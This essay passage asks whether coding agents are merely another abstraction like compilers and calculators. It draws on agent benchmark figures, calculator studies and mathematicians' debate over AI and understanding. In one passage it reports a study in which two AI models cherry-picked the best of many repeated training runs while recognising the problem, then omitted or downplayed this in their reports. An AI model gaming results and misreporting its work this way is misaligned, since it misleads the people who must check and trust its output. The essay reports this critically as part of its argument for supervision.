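A compiler is a program that translates the code a person writes into the far more detailed instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, but hardly any do now. Some people see an agent as another layer of translation. In their view, when Ines writes a request in English and the agent turns it into JavaScript, she has as little reason to read the JavaScript as most programmers have to read processor instructions.

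In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that people can use results they don't fully understand. Working out a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and today GPS does it for people with no expertise. He adds that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested.

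He is right that people depend on things they don't understand. Ines has never read her browser's code, and that has done her no harm. But browsers and compilers follow published rules, and millions of people would notice if they stopped. If she asks an agent to "add a like button to each note", the agent has to decide whether a colleague can like the same note twice or take a like back, and it may decide differently if she asks again tomorrow.

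| | Calculator | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | A sum | A complete program | A request in plain language |
| What the tool decides | Nothing | Mostly matters of speed and memory | Often most of the design |
| Same input twice | Same answer | Program that behaves the same way | Possibly a different program |
| What the person changes later | The sum | Her own program | The agent's code, by hand or with another request |

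The last row shows the biggest difference. A programmer who wants a change edits her own code and compiles it again, so she never has to look at the processor instructions. Ines can't treat her old requests as the program, because typing them all again in an empty folder would produce a different website. She has to maintain the code, even though she was supposed to be able to ignore it.

The comparison works better where software can check the result completely. Nguyen mentions formally verified proofs, in which a program such as Lean has checked every step. A mathematician can build on such a proof without following it, as long as she understands the statement it proves. The tests on Ines's website, by contrast, check only the cases that somebody thought of.

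### What calculators did to arithmetic

People who make the abstraction argument also cite calculators, whose effects on learning have been studied. In a 1986 meta-analysis of 79 studies, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work in every grade but the fourth, where long-term use seemed to hold back their basic skills. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that pupils improved when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests banned calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign of harm.

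The fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic was mostly wrong. Fourth-graders were the exception, perhaps because they are still learning the long multiplication and division that a calculator does for them.

The pupils in these studies still had a teacher and ordinary lessons, so the studies don't show that schools could have stopped teaching arithmetic. A calculator also leaves the pupil to decide whether to multiply or divide, the choice that Rohrer and Taylor's students practised with shuffled problems. An agent makes that choice as well as doing the calculation. A chatbot that solves a pasted word problem is closer to an agent than to a calculator. In the ALEKS records, students' odds of solving such problems under supervision fell after ChatGPT appeared.

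### Supervising work you couldn't do

Unlike GPS, which is almost never wrong, agents often make mistakes that someone has to notice. Noticing them takes knowledge, which people mostly get by doing the work themselves. Belshaw (2026) observes in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* that AI usually impresses people most outside their own field, where they are least able to judge it.

Agents often fail to finish tasks on their own, even for the people who build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, with nobody stepping in, the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which notes that researchers may also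 have become better at choosing what to hand over.

Agents do much better at some kinds of job than others, which their average success rate doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of jobs that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, so a user has to know which kind of job she is handing over.

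Other estimates are similar or lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that forecasters overrate agents. Its figures imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own routine work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average. Building a small website is easier than most of these tasks, so Ines can expect better results, though no study gives a figure for projects like hers.

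Failures do little harm when the learner can see them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes some that were harder to spot. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

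Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs many times. Scores vary a little by chance, so the best of many runs makes a useless method look good. The models' reasoning records show that they recognised this and did it anyway. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, Sol's left them out, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

Suppose Ines's agent trains the same network 20 times, gets scores between 82% and 86%, and reports 86%. To see the problem, she has to know that scores vary between runs, so that she can ask how many there were. Peter doesn't need to know that, because he can compare his forecast with the three months of orders he held back. His check would fail only if he tried 20 forecasts on the same three months and kept the best.

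How much a supervisor has to understand therefore depends on whether she can check the result without knowing how it was made. Ines can test a like button by clicking it, but she can't find out by clicking whether her login protects her colleagues' passwords. Research is even harder to check this way. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the unpublished paper's authors rejected both results. Someone who hadn't done the research might well have accepted them.

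### If agents get better

OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so an argument for understanding based on today's mistakes may not hold for long. Suppose an agent gets half of its tasks wrong and a knowledgeable user catches four out of five mistakes. She misses ten bad results in every hundred tasks. If a later agent gets only 5% wrong, a user who understands nothing and catches no mistakes misses five. For many small projects, a better agent would protect Ines more than a year of study would.

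But as agents improve, people also give them bigger jobs. A researcher at OpenAI who gave agents three-hour tasks in March and six-hour tasks in October would have seen the success rate rise from 23% to 35%, but most tasks would still have failed. Personal users of Codex now ask for much longer jobs than they did a year ago.

The mistakes that remain may also be the hardest to catch. Belshaw cites Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them. Pilots who rely on autopilot are the usual example. Shen and Tamkin found that people who had AI help did worst on debugging questions, which suggests that something similar could happen to programmers.

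Other models can do some of the checking. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He finds this saves time, but he doesn't take the models' agreement as proof that the argument is correct.

The companies also miss mistakes. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

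The case for supervision therefore weakens for small jobs with a visible result and lasts longest for work that is long, hard to check or dangerous to get wrong. Even for that work, it may not last forever. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the models.

### Understanding as the aim

The third position would hold even if agents made no mistakes. In early September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. That Friday, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

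The medallists argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could read them in a textbook. If an AI system produces solutions faster than anyone can digest them, the solutions stop being a sign of understanding. Working websites have already stopped being one. The medallists also say they often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, so a student who gets the answer from an AI system misses the point.

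Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He found that repeating this process with any power eventually gives a constant. He never proved the theorem, but when teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. Kapur found much the same thing in experiments on productive failure with school pupils.

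Gowers didn't sign because mathematicians want different things. Some work on problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, care at least as much about solving the problem. He didn't want to tell mathematicians like himself that their temperament was wrong.

Other critics went further. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people use many things they can't explain. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appeared alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but says that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares the loss to that of browsing library shelves, which people once treasured as a way of finding things and almost nobody does now.

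Some mathematicians expect understanding to survive if their institutions change. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, thinks people can come to understand more mathematics even as producing it depends less on them, but that understanding could stall if universities don't adapt. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want universities to judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examination, and less by papers alone. Their proposal resembles the Stanford tutorials, where students had to solve a problem at the board.

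These writers disagree partly about whether people can fully understand a solution they had no part in finding. They argue from experience rather than from tests. Gowers's story suggests that trying to find a solution matters, while the research on worked examples suggests that beginners can learn a lot from a finished solution if they study it properly.

Ines could agree with different people depending on what she is working on. She reads about antibiotic resistance because she wants to understand it, so a correct report that she can't follow is no use to her. She wants the drug-shortage form mostly because her colleagues need it, so Nguyen's view suits her better there.

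### Giving up a skill and never having it

Suppose a programmer who has written database queries for ten years and Ines, who has never written one, both leave their queries to an agent. Unlike Ines, the programmer can recognise a query that returns the wrong notes, can take over if the agent gets stuck, and would probably relearn the rest quickly.

Belshaw uses "unlearning" for choosing to give up a skill that is no longer valuable to you. Following Harry Braverman, who wrote about work and automation in the 1970s, he thinks it matters who makes the decision. He also cites medical teachers who distinguish losing a skill, picking up the AI's errors, and "never-skilling", or never building the foundations. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI may have lost some skill without being asked whether they wanted to. Ines risks never-skilling, the part of knowledge debt that she would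 carry into every later project.

Never learning something can be a sensible choice, as it is for Peter. But Belshaw's test is hard for Ines to use, because it requires judging whether a skill is still valuable, and a beginner can hardly judge that about a skill she doesn't have.

She could do a task by hand once or twice before leaving it to the agent. After writing a few queries and getting one wrong, she would know roughly what she was giving up and what a mistake looks like. That takes an evening or two per skill, which is too long to do for everything the agent does on her site. For the rest, she will have to rely on a course outline or on somebody who has the skill.
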